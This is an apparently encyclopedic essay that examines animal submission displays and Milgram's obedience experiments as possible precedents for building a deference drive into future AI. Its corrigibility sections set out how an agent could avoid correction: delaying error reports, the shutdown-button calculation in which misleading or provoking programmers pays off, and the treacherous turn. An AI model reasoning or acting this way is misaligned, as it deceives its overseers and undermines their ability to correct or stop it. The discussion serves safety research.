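# Submission, appeasement and obedience in animals and humans as precedents for engineered deference

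## What a deference drive is and what would count as a precedent

Deference means letting someone else's will determine what one does. Animals defer when they back away from a rival over food. People defer to officers, doctors, parents and friends who know the way. A deference drive is a proposed built-in reward signal that would make a future artificial intelligence (AI) find it rewarding to yield to its human supervisors. The AI researchers who propose it point to animal submission and human obedience as evidence that such drives can exist. The strength of that evidence depends on the details of each case. A dog that gives way to a bigger dog may well be acting on an innate drive, but it might stop giving way once it has outgrown the other dog.

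### Corrigibility and order-following

The designers want a property called corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used the word for an AI system that cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. An agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by continuing to run and keeping its current goal, so it has a reason to resist a shutdown or a change of goal even without malice or a survival instinct. Soares and colleagues set four minimum requirements. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds.

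Corrigibility differs from carrying out every order. Suppose a company has an AI move its customer records to a new database by Friday. Halfway through, a supervisor sees something odd and tells it to stop. An AI that carries out every order will stop, because that is its latest order. But if it had foreseen an interruption that would keep it from finishing by Friday, it could have held back an error report until the job was done, or run the riskiest steps at night while the supervisor was asleep, without disobeying anyone. A corrigible AI would send the error report at once and leave the stop command working. It would also refuse another user's order to disable the stop command, which the order-following AI would obey. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) builds goals for this kind of situation. They allow changes that arrive through designated channels and give the agent an incentive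 to allow overrides in the middle of an action.

So an AI can refuse an order and still be corrigible. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in the constitution it wrote for them, not to undermine humans' ability to oversee and correct them. A passage of the constitution quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lets Claude decline all or part of a task, like a conscientious objector, as long as it is open about doing so. The passage rules out pretending to help while deliberately doing worse work.

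Following orders literally also has drawbacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old". According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, an agent that infers what an imperfectly rational person prefers can serve that person better than one that follows the literal instruction. This result also poses a problem for corrigibility, since an agent confident in its reading of someone's preferences might decide that "stop" was a mistake.

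A submissive agent yields because it believes the other party can beat or hurt it. In the database example, it stops because it expects to be punished for continuing. The same expectation gives it a reason to praise a bad plan and keep quiet about the error, but corrigibility requires it to report the error even when the report is unwelcome. Corrigibility also requires the agent to keep yielding after the threat is gone, and the submissive agent yielded only out of fear.

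In practice these categories overlap. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) makes the human's power to correct the agent the agent's only goal, and an agent with that goal should recognize that ordinary orders bear on that power too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a narrower demand, concentrating on shutdown requests in specified circumstances and setting aside deception and the repair of safety measures. A precedent from animals or people might be relevant to the narrower demand but much less so to the broader one.

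### Where a programmer would write the drive

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by the same broad principles as the human brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless early in life and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits in advance.

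The Steering Subsystem can act alone. In a mouse, an expanding dark shape overhead, which may be a hawk, triggers an escape circuit without any learning. The Steering Subsystem also trains the other part, mainly by sending reward signals. In a picture Byrnes admits is too simple, a squirrel's cortex and a human's run roughly similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards high social status. He calls the components of this reward function innate drives. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because it takes years of learning to have the concept of debt.

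Most evolutionary psychologists reject this, according to Byrnes's roundup of opinion in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. They include Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains innate modules. For the question of deference, the exact boundary matters less than two weaker claims, that some reward signals are innate and that they shape social behaviour. The evidence for these is better. Byrnes points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and to others that orchestrate parenting and sociality. He expects the same to hold for humans. In Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a different author reports having proposed in 2016 that evolution supplied the brain with many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

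A brain-like AGI would have a reward function too, and its programmers could write whatever they liked there, so it is the obvious place to put a deference drive. The learned part has nothing to edit at the start, when its contents are random, and later it holds an enormous number of unlabelled entries that keep changing. Learning would not supply the motive by itself either. Byrnes observes that MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves forever if programmers set its reward permanently to zero. He also thinks that a system can be intelligent without having social motives, and gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it but are not moved by it. These points apply to brain-like systems. Byrnes regards today's language models as a different class of algorithm, with abilities that come overwhelmingly from imitation.

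A programmer who has a place to write the drive still needs to know what to write. Byrnes lists "do whatever my human supervisor wants" among the drives that a programmer might dream up, but adds that no one knows how to implement it. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts, and "supervisor" and "wants" are both learned concepts. Mice get round this problem for hawks with a crude, genetically specified detector for dark shapes. An animal that submits must have some comparable way of recognising whom to submit to, which is partly why the animal cases are worth studying.

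Another difficulty is how much reward the agent should get for deferring. Soares and colleagues examined a very simple version in which an agent takes one action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The agent receives the value of its ordinary task if the button isn't pressed, and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if it is.

The problem appears in an invented example where the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. Honest work is then worth 5 + 0.5*c*. The agent can mislead the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to one tenth but lowers the task's value to 9. Misleading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, which is more than honest work whenever *c* is below 7.75. If the agent instead provokes the programmers, the task's value also falls to 9, but the chance of a press rises to nine tenths. Provocation is worth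 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is more than honest work whenever *c* is above 10.25.

A drive that rewards deference too little therefore makes the agent avoid correction, while too large a reward makes it misbehave so that somebody will press the button. Manipulation should get easier as the agent gets cleverer, and the safe range then narrows towards exactly 10, where the agent is indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues gave general proofs of both failures, and in 2015 they had no design that met all their requirements. But their agent maximises expected utility, and a brain-like system with a mix of drives might not.

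### Four kinds of yielding

The literature on animals and people uses several words that everyday speech runs together.

Submission is behaviour by which an animal yields to a rival and signals that it will not compete. For example, when two dogs reach the same bone, one may lower its body, tuck its tail and leave the bone to the other.

Appeasement is a signal that lowers another's aggression or anger toward the signaller. For example, a driver cuts into a queue of traffic and raises a hand in apology, and the driver behind stops hooting. The first driver keeps the place in the queue, so appeasement doesn't require giving anything up.

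Obedience is doing what an authority orders because the authority orders it. For example, a driver with a green light stops because a police officer raises a hand, without waiting to hear the reason.

Prestige is rank that others grant freely because of someone's skill or knowledge, rather than rank won by threat. Walkers on a mountain, for example, follow whoever they think knows the path, and stop following her if she turns out to be lost.

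### Five questions for every precedent

Any of these might be a precedent for a deference drive. How good a precedent it is depends on the answers to five questions, which the example of the police officer at the junction can illustrate.

1. What triggers the deference? Here it is a uniform and a raised hand. The condition that must hold for a drive to operate is its gate, and a gate can be much cruder than the purpose it serves.
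2. To whom does the deference go? The driver stops for any officer, and also for a convincing impostor, but perhaps not for the same officer in a bathing suit.
3. Which competing motives does it override? Being late for work, certainly. With a passenger bleeding in the back seat the driver may go through.
4. Does it hold when nobody is watching? The nearest test is the same driver at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning.
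5. Does it hold when the one who defers becomes stronger? A car can go straight over a person on foot, and drivers stop anyway. But the officer has a police force and a court behind the raised hand, so the driver is stronger for a few seconds at most. With any case in which the strong seem to yield to the weak, it is worth asking what stands behind the weaker party.

If an AI were weaker than its supervisors, good answers to the first three questions might be enough, because people could watch it and switch it off when the drive failed. The fourth question starts to matter when people can no longer follow what the AI is doing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens, especially at machine scale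 and speed. Even if every action were logged, such a system would effectively be unobserved for much of its working life.

The fifth question is about enforcement, since people might see exactly what an AI was doing and still be unable to stop it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that pursues the goal its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn. That agent deceives people, but an animal that yields only to stronger rivals would also stop yielding once it grew strong enough, without any deceit. An AI with a drive copied from that animal could pass every test its designers ran while they were still more powerful than it was. Deference based on prestige has a similar weakness, since an AI that deferred to people for their superior knowledge would have less reason to do so as its own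 knowledge grew.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a paradox in which a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. That seems to require that (1) it values accepting them, (2) its architecture makes escape impossible however clever it is, or (3) it lacks the ability to escape. The third option contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent, and nobody has demonstrated the architecture that the second requires. A deference drive is an attempt at the first, which the paper regards as the alignment problem restated. The paper leaves open that a capable agent might come to endorse corrigibility through its own reasoning.

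In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes tentatively concludes that some motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. When he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He argues that such a motive wouldn't restrain a superintelligence that could make plans in which nobody would ever catch it. But on reflection he doubts that fear of exposure is what keeps him honest. He minds the thought of discovery even when the other person wouldn't much care about the lie, and he will happily annoy people when he is confident that he is right, so he attributes his honesty mostly to pride in being honest. The evidence is thin, since it is largely his own introspection. His one historical example is Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of power in Singapore, though he concedes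 that Lee's power was never absolute.

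## Pecking orders and submission displays, 1872 to 1967

### Darwin's dog

Charles Darwin noticed that a dog greeting its master reverses almost everything it does when it is about to attack. In his 1872 book on the expression of the emotions, he described a dog advancing on someone it takes for a stranger, with its body stiff, its tail rigid and erect, its ears forward and the hair bristling along its neck and back. When the dog realises that the person is its master, its body sinks or even crouches, its tail drops and wags, its hair goes smooth and its ears fold back.

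Darwin explained a dog's hostile posture as preparation for a fight, but he could see no direct use for the friendly one. He attributed it to the principle of antithesis, which holds that if one state of mind habitually produces certain movements, the opposite state tends to produce the opposite movements, whether or not they are useful. He found the same pattern in cats. A cat ready to fight crouches and lashes its tail, while an affectionate cat stands up, arches its back slightly and holds its tail still and upright. A friendly cat therefore looks very different from a friendly dog, though each roughly reverses its own species' fighting posture.

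Biologists no longer accept the kind of inheritance Darwin used to explain these linked habits, in which animals acquired them over generations of use and passed them on. The modern explanation is that the animal receiving the signals can tell two opposite messages apart more easily if they look as different as possible. Reddon, Ruberto and Reader (2021), in *Submission signals in animal groups*, give the example of the red-backed salamander, which threatens by arching its body high off the ground and submits by pressing it flat. They know of no quantitative survey of how general the pattern is, so the evidence for it still consists of well-chosen examples.

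Darwin thought a dog's crouching posture expressed affection, but later writers interpreted similar postures in wolves as signs of defeat. Debate over that interpretation continued into the 1960s.

### Who pecks whom

Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a Norwegian zoologist, began studying deference in hens as a boy. *The Chicken-hearted Origins of the 'Pecking Order'* (El-Hai, 2016) describes how he named the hens on family holidays outside Kristiania, now Oslo, and learned to recognise each one. He kept notebooks on which hen pecked which, and published his findings in 1922. In any pair, one hen pecked and the other did not peck back, until a fight between them reversed their roles. According to Word Histories' *‘pecking order’* (2025), the English phrase dates from 1927, when K. C. Creasy translated a book by the German zoologist Friedrich Alverdes that discussed this work.

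In a small flock, the pairs formed a nearly straight ranking, from a top hen that pecked all the others to a bottom hen that pecked none. If a coin toss decided each of the 45 pairs in a flock of ten, a perfectly straight ranking would turn up only about once in ten million flocks. On average, 30 of the 120 possible trios would be triangles, in which A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A.

Schjelderup-Ebbe saw some triangles, in which hen A pecks B, B pecks C and C pecks A. Groeneveld, Brat and colleagues report that triangles occur in flocks of about 40 hens, which also take longer to settle into an order. Forty hens form 780 pairs, and hens find it harder to tell so many birds apart because they recognise each other mainly by the head and neck.

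A hen therefore defers to particular birds that she remembers. EPFL's encyclopedia entry *Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe* adds that rank did not necessarily follow strength or age. If so, some hens may have given way to birds they could have beaten, at least until the next fight, though a list of pecks can't show who would have won.

### How turning away could stop an attack

The research on hens also did not explain how yielding stops an attack once it has begun. Niko Tinbergen, a Dutch ethologist (a biologist who studies animal behaviour) at Oxford, and his students looked for the answer in gulls.

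Male black-headed gulls threaten one another in their nesting colonies, which spaces out the nests. *Ritualization of courtship postures of Larus ridibundus L*, a commentary on three short films of the birds, describes this spacing as vital to the survival of the broods. But a female looking for a mate has to land in a male's territory, where she looks much like an intruder, and the male threatens her. A threatening gull typically points its bill and dark brown face at its opponent. The male and female then turn their heads away, so each sees the white back of the other's head instead. According to Tinbergen, this removes the sight that was provoking attack, and the tendency to attack drops enough for the two birds to stand close together. The hostility fades over repeated meetings.

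Turning the head away probably began as a simpler movement, which may have been the first part of leaving. Ethologists call the incomplete start of an action, such as a bird's crouch before it takes off, an intention movement. In *Original Sources of Displays*, Moynihan (1955) analysed one of the gulls' threat postures as a standardised mixture of the beginnings of attack and retreat. If turning the head away calmed other birds, natural selection would have exaggerated the movement and fixed its form, a process ethologists call ritualisation.

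Kittiwakes are gulls that nest on cliff ledges. The chick of a ground-nesting gull can run from an attacker, but a kittiwake chick that ran would fall. Esther Cullen, one of Tinbergen's students, found that kittiwake chicks turn their heads away instead, showing a black band on the back of the neck.

A submission display works only if the loser gives a signal and the signal inhibits the winner's attack. In *King Solomon's Ring*, a popular book of 1949, Konrad Lorenz described what happens when the winner does not respond to the signal. A beaten turkey lies down with its neck stretched out, and a victorious turkey circles it and makes passes at it but does not strike. In captivity turkeys sometimes fight peacocks, and the peacock nearly always wins, although the turkey is heavier and stronger. When the turkey lies down, the peacock goes on pecking and kicking. The blows block the turkey's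 urge to escape, so it stays where it is and may die even though it still has most of its strength.

An engineer who copied only the turkey's submission would get an agent that submits to anyone who defeats it, including people who mean harm.

### The wolf that could not bite

Lorenz's best-known example was a fight between two timber wolves at Whipsnade, a zoo in England. By his account, an older wolf drove a younger one back against the fence. Both then froze, and the younger wolf held its head away so that its bare neck was less than an inch from the other's teeth. The older wolf growled and snapped at the air. Lorenz insisted that it wanted to bite and could not. The restraint lasted only while the loser held the posture, and the victor attacked again if the loser tried to slip away too soon. The loser usually escaped when the victor went off to urinate on the nearest upright object.

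Lorenz argued that because a wolf can kill another wolf with a bite, wolves would have exterminated themselves if a restraint had not evolved along with their teeth. Doves never needed such a restraint, since a dove can do little harm to another that is free to fly off. In *On Aggression* he generalized that the most dangerous predators have the most reliable inhibitions against killing their own kind. The wolf story reached a wide public. Time's *The Patient Naturalist* described the wolf as psychologically incapable of killing a rival that bares its neck.

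The winning wolf is a more useful precedent than the loser for making a strong agent defer to a weak one, because nothing outside the winner makes it stop. But even if Lorenz was right, the loser gains very little. The winner refrains from biting while the loser stands still, and otherwise does what it likes.

Rudolf Schenkel, a Swiss zoologist, thought Lorenz had confused the superior wolf with the inferior one. Schenkel had watched captive wolves at Basel Zoo and published a long study of their expressions in 1947. Twenty years later he wrote that the wolf with its jaws near the other's neck is always the inferior one, a remark quoted in the Professor's House pet-care article *Is Your Dog Dominant, or Just Feeling Anxious?* He thought the superior wolf exposes its neck because it is not afraid, and the inferior wolf does not dare to bite. Ordinary fear of a stronger animal would then explain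 the whole scene, and Lorenz's claim of a special inhibition would lose its best evidence. Lorenz had told the fight as a story, without counts, so readers could not check which wolf was which.

In the same 1967 paper, Schenkel defined submission as an inferior animal's effort to be on friendly terms with a superior, and divided it into two forms. In active submission, a wolf approaches in a low crouch with its ears back and nudges or licks the superior's mouth, as a cub does when it begs for food. In passive submission, it lies on its side or back and exposes its belly, as a cub does while its mother cleans it. Schenkel traced both forms to the bond between cub and parent, and thought that an animal could submit without being defeated. He also thought that submission worked only if the superior was already inclined to be tolerant. His account again linked submission to affection, which Darwin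 had seen in his dog.

The same posture can mean different things, which makes these interpretations harder to test. One picture in *How Animals Communicate* shows a top-ranking wolf presenting its groin to a subordinate for grooming, and another shows a South American fox presenting its groin to a handler in submission. In *Down but Not Out*, Norman (2014) doubts that a dog on its back is necessarily submitting and argues that the position helps dogs play.

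### Wild packs

Another weakness of most of the classic wolf studies was that zookeepers had assembled the packs from unrelated animals. In *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, the American biologist David Mech (1999) compared studying such packs to studying human family life in refugee camps. After 13 summers observing wild wolves on Ellesmere Island in arctic Canada, he concluded that a typical pack is a family led by the parents. Science Norway quotes him as having seen no dominance fights there in that time. *Schenkel’s Classic Wolf Behavior Study Available in English*, a notice on Mech's website, identifies Schenkel's 1947 study as the source of the outmoded idea that an alpha wolf fights its way to the top of its pack.

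Wild wolves do submit to one another. Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* reports that in Mech's pack everyone deferred to the breeding male, everyone except him deferred to the breeding female, and the youngest pups deferred to their older siblings. The captive studies had attributed submission to losing a fight, whereas Mech's *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* explains the hierarchy mainly by age, sex and who is breeding. Schenkel's derivation of submission from cub behaviour fits this better than Lorenz's account of a duel does, even though Schenkel's wolves lived in a zoo.

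Young wolves defer to parents they depend on for food and have known all their lives. They usually leave at two or three years old to look for a mate, so observers of wild packs seldom see whether offspring would keep deferring to parents who had grown old and weak.

### When submission fails

Lorenz gave his own examples of fights in which nothing protected the loser. He once put a male turtle-dove and a female ring-dove in a roomy cage, hoping to cross the two species, and left for Vienna. The next day he found the male on the floor, his head, neck and back plucked and flayed, with the female still pecking at the wound. He wrote that roe-bucks kept in small enclosures sooner or later corner the other deer and gore them to death, including females and young. He blamed the cages, reasoning that in the wild the loser runs or flies away, so these species had never needed an inhibition against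 attacking it.

The dove case is weaker than he made it sound. The two birds belonged to different species, so the ring-dove may have had an inhibition that the turtle-dove's signals failed to trigger, which is how he explained the peacock case. The roe-deer case doesn't have this problem, and some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Reddon and colleagues expect submission signals to matter most where an animal cannot flee, and they cite work on the daffodil cichlid, a group-living fish whose subordinates submit more when their territory has fewer shelters.

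Some apparent submission signals do not work as signals. Rolling onto its back inhibits further attack on a Norway rat, but a house mouse that does the same is just as likely to be bitten, though the position protects its back and rump and leaves it ready to counter-attack or escape. Even a real signal can fail if the rest of the animal's behaviour contradicts it. A veiled chameleon darkens when it gives up, and its opponent's aggression quickly falls. When experimenters gave chameleons a submissive colour that did not match their behaviour, dominant animals attacked them more than the controls.

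Whether submission prevents violence also depends on group boundaries. Neighbouring wolf packs mostly avoid each other, but when they meet, unrestrained fighting is likely, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that submission stops a wolf from biting. Within a chimpanzee community, a subordinate crouches and grunts softly to a superior, and this usually keeps the peace. But between 1974 and 1977, at Gombe in Tanzania, Jane Goodall's field team recorded males of one community attacking the males of a smaller group that had split off from it. Several attackers would hold a victim down and beat him, and they eventually wiped out the smaller group's males. The attackers had known some of these males for years, and both sides had the full set of appeasement signals. The inhibitions that had worked between companions did not carry over to those who had become outsiders, and a signal aimed at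 one attacker may do little when several are attacking.

### The case for an inborn component

Darwin argued that the postures of dogs and cats were innate because they were almost identical across breeds and in young and old animals. That is reasonable evidence that the loser's half of the mechanism is innate. Lorenz added an argument from anatomy, which animals do not learn. Young water-rails, which are marsh birds, have a bare red patch on the back of the head that turns a deeper red when they present it to an older, stronger bird. The turkey that lies still under a peacock's spurs also seems to be following a fixed programme rather than doing what it has learned works.

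The evidence for the winner's restraint was much weaker. Lorenz assumed that this restraint was inborn because it seemed necessary for the species to survive, but an animal could also learn it from its companions. Darwin thought puppies and kittens had some instinctive knowledge not to bite too hard in play, but he noted that they sometimes do and that a squeal follows, which could teach them to bite more gently. To separate instinct from learning, an experimenter would have to raise animals without such lessons and then show them a submissive posture, rather than watch packs in zoos.

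The tendency to yield may be innate in hens, but a chick cannot hatch knowing which of its flockmates will outrank it. Each hen has to learn this by meeting the others and remembering their faces.

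## Milgram's obedience experiments, 1961 to 1974

In experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University, most participants in the standard version kept hurting a stranger, or believed they did, because a man they had met a few minutes earlier told them to, though he could not punish them for refusing. Milgram was thinking of the Nazi murder of Europe's Jews, which required a very large number of people to carry out orders, and he wanted to know how far an ordinary person would obey against conscience. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, count 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 participants in all.

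### The procedure

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram writes that he advertised in a New Haven newspaper for people to take part in a study of memory and learning. Only 296 replied, so he also wrote to several thousand people from the telephone directory. The participants, all men in most versions, included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. They received about $4.50 for an hour, and the experimenter told them the money was theirs whatever happened next.

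Two men arrived for each session, but one of them, a mild-mannered accountant of 47, worked for Milgram. A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. He told them the study was about how punishment affects learning, and had them draw slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", but the accountant pretended to have drawn the other role. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. He said the shocks might be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

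The participant sat at a shock generator with thirty switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock to convince him that the machine worked. Then he read out pairs of words and tested the learner on them. After each wrong answer he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one step for the next mistake. The learner, who never received a shock, gave about three wrong answers for every right one.

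In pilot sessions the learner kept quiet and almost everyone continued to the highest shock level, which left Milgram little variation in obedience to measure. He therefore had the learner protest. In the first full experiment, which Milgram (1963) reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent. In the second, participants heard his voice through the wall. He grunted at 75 volts, shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful, and demanded to leave at 150. By 270 he was screaming. At 300 he refused to answer any more questions, and after 330 he made no further sound. The experimenter told participants to count silence as a wrong answer.

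In the published script, the experimenter had four replies, or prods, to use in order whenever a participant balked. He asked the participant to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that the participant had no other choice. If the participant still refused, the session ended. Haslam and colleagues note that archive research has since found discrepancies between this script and the actual sessions.

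### The forecast and the first result

Milgram described the experiment to 110 people, among them psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults, and asked what they would do in it. All 110 said they would disobey at some point. He also asked for predictions about other people. The psychiatrists expected most participants to stop by 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. They predicted that about 4% would reach 300 volts and about one in a thousand would give the highest shock.

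In the first experiment, 26 of the 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. The psychiatrists had imagined a learner who spoke, so their predictions are better compared with the second experiment, in which 25 of 40 continued to the maximum. Milgram's magazine article *The Perils of Obedience* gives that figure for his "first experiment", which is one reason popular accounts disagree about the number.

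Few participants seem to have obeyed lightly. Milgram saw them sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 laughed nervously, and he had to halt one session when an encyclopedia salesman had a violent fit of laughter. After the session, participants rated the pain of the last few shocks they had given on a 14-point scale, and the average was 13.42. Most apparently believed that the shocks were real, though those who went on to 450 volts assuming a hoax, or who suspected one only afterwards, might not have reported their beliefs clearly.

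### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram then changed one feature after another. The counts below come from Haslam and colleagues, except the count for the version in which two experimenters disagree, which comes from Milgram's book.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner in next room, protests aloud | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
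| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Participant must force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
| Learner protests aloud and mentions a heart condition (the later standard version) | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Run-down office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5 |
| Two fellow teachers rebel | 4 of 40 | 10 |
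| A fellow teacher presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
| Experimenter leaves and puts a fellow teacher in charge | 11 of 20 | 55 |
| Experimenter leaves and a fellow teacher takes charge unasked | 4 of 20 | 20 |
| Two experimenters disagree at 150 volts | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. By the usual statistical test, two groups of 40 have to differ by about nine people before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. When Milgram repeated the heart-condition version with a softer experimenter and a tougher-looking learner, 20 people went to the end instead of 26, and he reasonably did not treat the difference as meaningful. The drop at the run-down office, seven people, is also too small to rule out chance. The office was in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and supposedly belonged to "Research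 Associates of Bridgeport", a firm that Milgram had invented. One participant wrote afterwards that the bare walls had made him wonder how he could know "that these guys are legit". When Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, the site was not among the eight factors that had a reliable effect.

Obedience fell by more than half when participants had to hold the learner's hand down, compared with when the learner could only pound on a wall. Defiant peers had an even larger effect. In that version, the participant shared the teaching with two of Milgram's confederates, one of whom quit at 150 volts and the other at 210. Of the 40 participants, 36 then refused to finish, though most of them denied that the confederates had influenced them. Obedient confederates had much less influence. *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports that compliance did not reliably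 increase when both confederates obeyed blindly, perhaps because the experimenter had already persuaded nearly everyone who could be persuaded.

Obedience depended heavily on who gave the order. In one version, the experimenter left the building after a telephone call, before he had said anything about shock levels. A second supposed volunteer then proposed, as his own idea, going up one step after each mistake. Only 4 of 20 participants followed him to the end. When the experimenter put the supposed volunteer in charge before leaving, 11 of 20 did. The experimenter could apparently pass on his authority with a few words.

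Participants deferred to an experimenter who was really a high school teacher and to a Bridgeport firm that did not exist, much as a driver might stop for an impostor in a police uniform. Their obedience seems to have depended on a coat, a desk and a confident manner.

Obedience had little to do with physical strength. After 16 participants had refused to follow the self-appointed organiser, he took over the switches himself. Almost all of them protested, and five took physical action against him or the generator. One large man lifted him out of his chair and threw him into a corner. Participants stayed polite to the real experimenter even when they defied him, though they were no weaker than the five who intervened and, by Milgram's account, he had no special powers to enforce his orders. This is better evidence for deference without fear than anything in the wolf or hen studies. But it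 shows only that obedience to someone who isn't physically stronger can last for an hour, and the experimenter still had, or appeared to have, superior knowledge.

### Orders by telephone

The telephone version comes closest to testing whether people still obey when nobody is watching. The experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. The number of participants who continued to the end dropped from 26 to 9. In a similar version with recorded instructions, it was 15.

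When the experimenter was out of the room, several participants continued the session but gave lower shocks than they were supposed to, which Milgram had not seen when the experimenter was present. Some assured the experimenter over the telephone that they were raising the voltage as instructed, while they repeatedly pressed the lowest switch. Milgram does not say how many did this. He thought they found it easier to deceive the experimenter than to break with him openly.

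The participants who lied to the experimenter are easy to sympathise with, since their lies spared the learner. But the experimenter's only information came from the participants, and an AI's supervisors would have the same problem. An AI that disagreed with its instructions and lied in this way would look obedient in every report it made. A corrigible AI would have to refuse openly, which these participants avoided doing.

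Other participants deferred just as fully when they were alone. Pasqual Gino, a water inspector, telephoned three times during the session, the last time because he could no longer hear the learner. The experimenter told him to continue. He did, although he thought the learner was probably dead, and said months later that it hadn't bothered him because he had done his job. When a participant had refused orders by telephone, the experimenter could often get him to resume by walking back into the room. So surveillance does not explain all of the obedience, but for many participants, orders by telephone were not enough to keep them going despite the learner's screams.

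### Orders to stop

Almost all discussion of Milgram concerns orders to continue, but he also tried several orders to stop, which are more relevant to anyone who wants to build an AI that accepts correction.

In one version, the learner cried out in pain but wanted to go on. At 150 volts the experimenter ordered the participant to stop because of the learner's heart. The learner objected that a friend had gone to the end and that stopping would be an affront to his manliness. All 20 participants stopped. In another version, a supposed volunteer was nervous about the shocks, so the experimenter agreed to sit in the chair first. At 150 volts the experimenter shouted that he had had enough, but the volunteer insisted that the shocks continue. Again all 20 participants stopped, and many rushed next door to unstrap the experimenter. In a third version, at 150 volts one experimenter ordered the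 participant to stop and a second ordered him to continue. Eighteen of the 20 participants stopped there, one had already stopped, and one gave a single further shock.

Participants appeared almost perfectly obedient when ordered to stop giving shocks, while 26 of 40 obeyed orders to continue. Milgram concluded that the source of an order mattered and its content did not. But participants also wanted to stop, so an order to do so was mostly a relief. When he let 40 people choose the shock level themselves, they averaged 3.6 steps up the board, or about 54 volts, which is below the level of the learner's first grunt, and 38 of them never went past 150 volts.

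The variation that put the experimenter in the learner's chair is an especially doubtful case. Only an ordinary man urged the participant on, and 16 of 20 participants had refused to obey such a man when the learner was also ordinary. The participants said that they had stopped out of kindness and would have done so for anyone. Milgram thought they were fooling themselves, since so many people had ignored an ordinary learner's screams, but those people had an experimenter telling them to go on.

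The version in which two experimenters disagreed is better evidence. A single experimenter would have taken most participants well past 150 volts, but that effect disappeared as soon as a second one said "stop". Even so, the two orders may have cancelled out, leaving participants to follow their own wish to stop. A participant who was keen to continue might have followed the order to go on. Haslam and colleagues also report that 4 of 20 people reached 450 volts in a second part of this version, which the book does not describe.

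In one further version, an experimenter's demand to stop usually failed. Two experimenters tossed a coin to decide which of them would replace an absent learner. At 150 volts the one in the learner's chair demanded to be let out, and his colleague at the desk told the participant to go on. Thirteen of the 20 participants continued to the highest shock, so the experimenter fared no better than the usual learner, an accountant. He had the same grey coat and credentials as before, but he was no longer at the desk. Milgram compared him to a king in a dungeon whom nobody obeys any more. This was the only version in which an experimenter's demand to stop faced an order to continue from someone with a better claim to be in charge. It is a discouraging precedent for a supervisor who tries to halt a system after somebody else has taken over the controls.

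Milgram did not test whether people obey an order to stop when they badly want to carry on. A proper test might have an experimenter tell someone to stop a quiz one question short of a large prize, give no reason, and leave the room with the quiz still running. An AI that has until Friday to move a customer database is closer to that quiz contestant than to Milgram's participants, because it has been set to finish the task.

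### The agentic state and the argument from machines

Milgram explained obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as the instrument of someone else's wishes. Its opposite is autonomy, in which he sees himself as acting on his own. On this account an obedient person still has moral feelings, but they are now about doing the job well and answering to the authority. He no longer feels responsible for what the job does to anyone.

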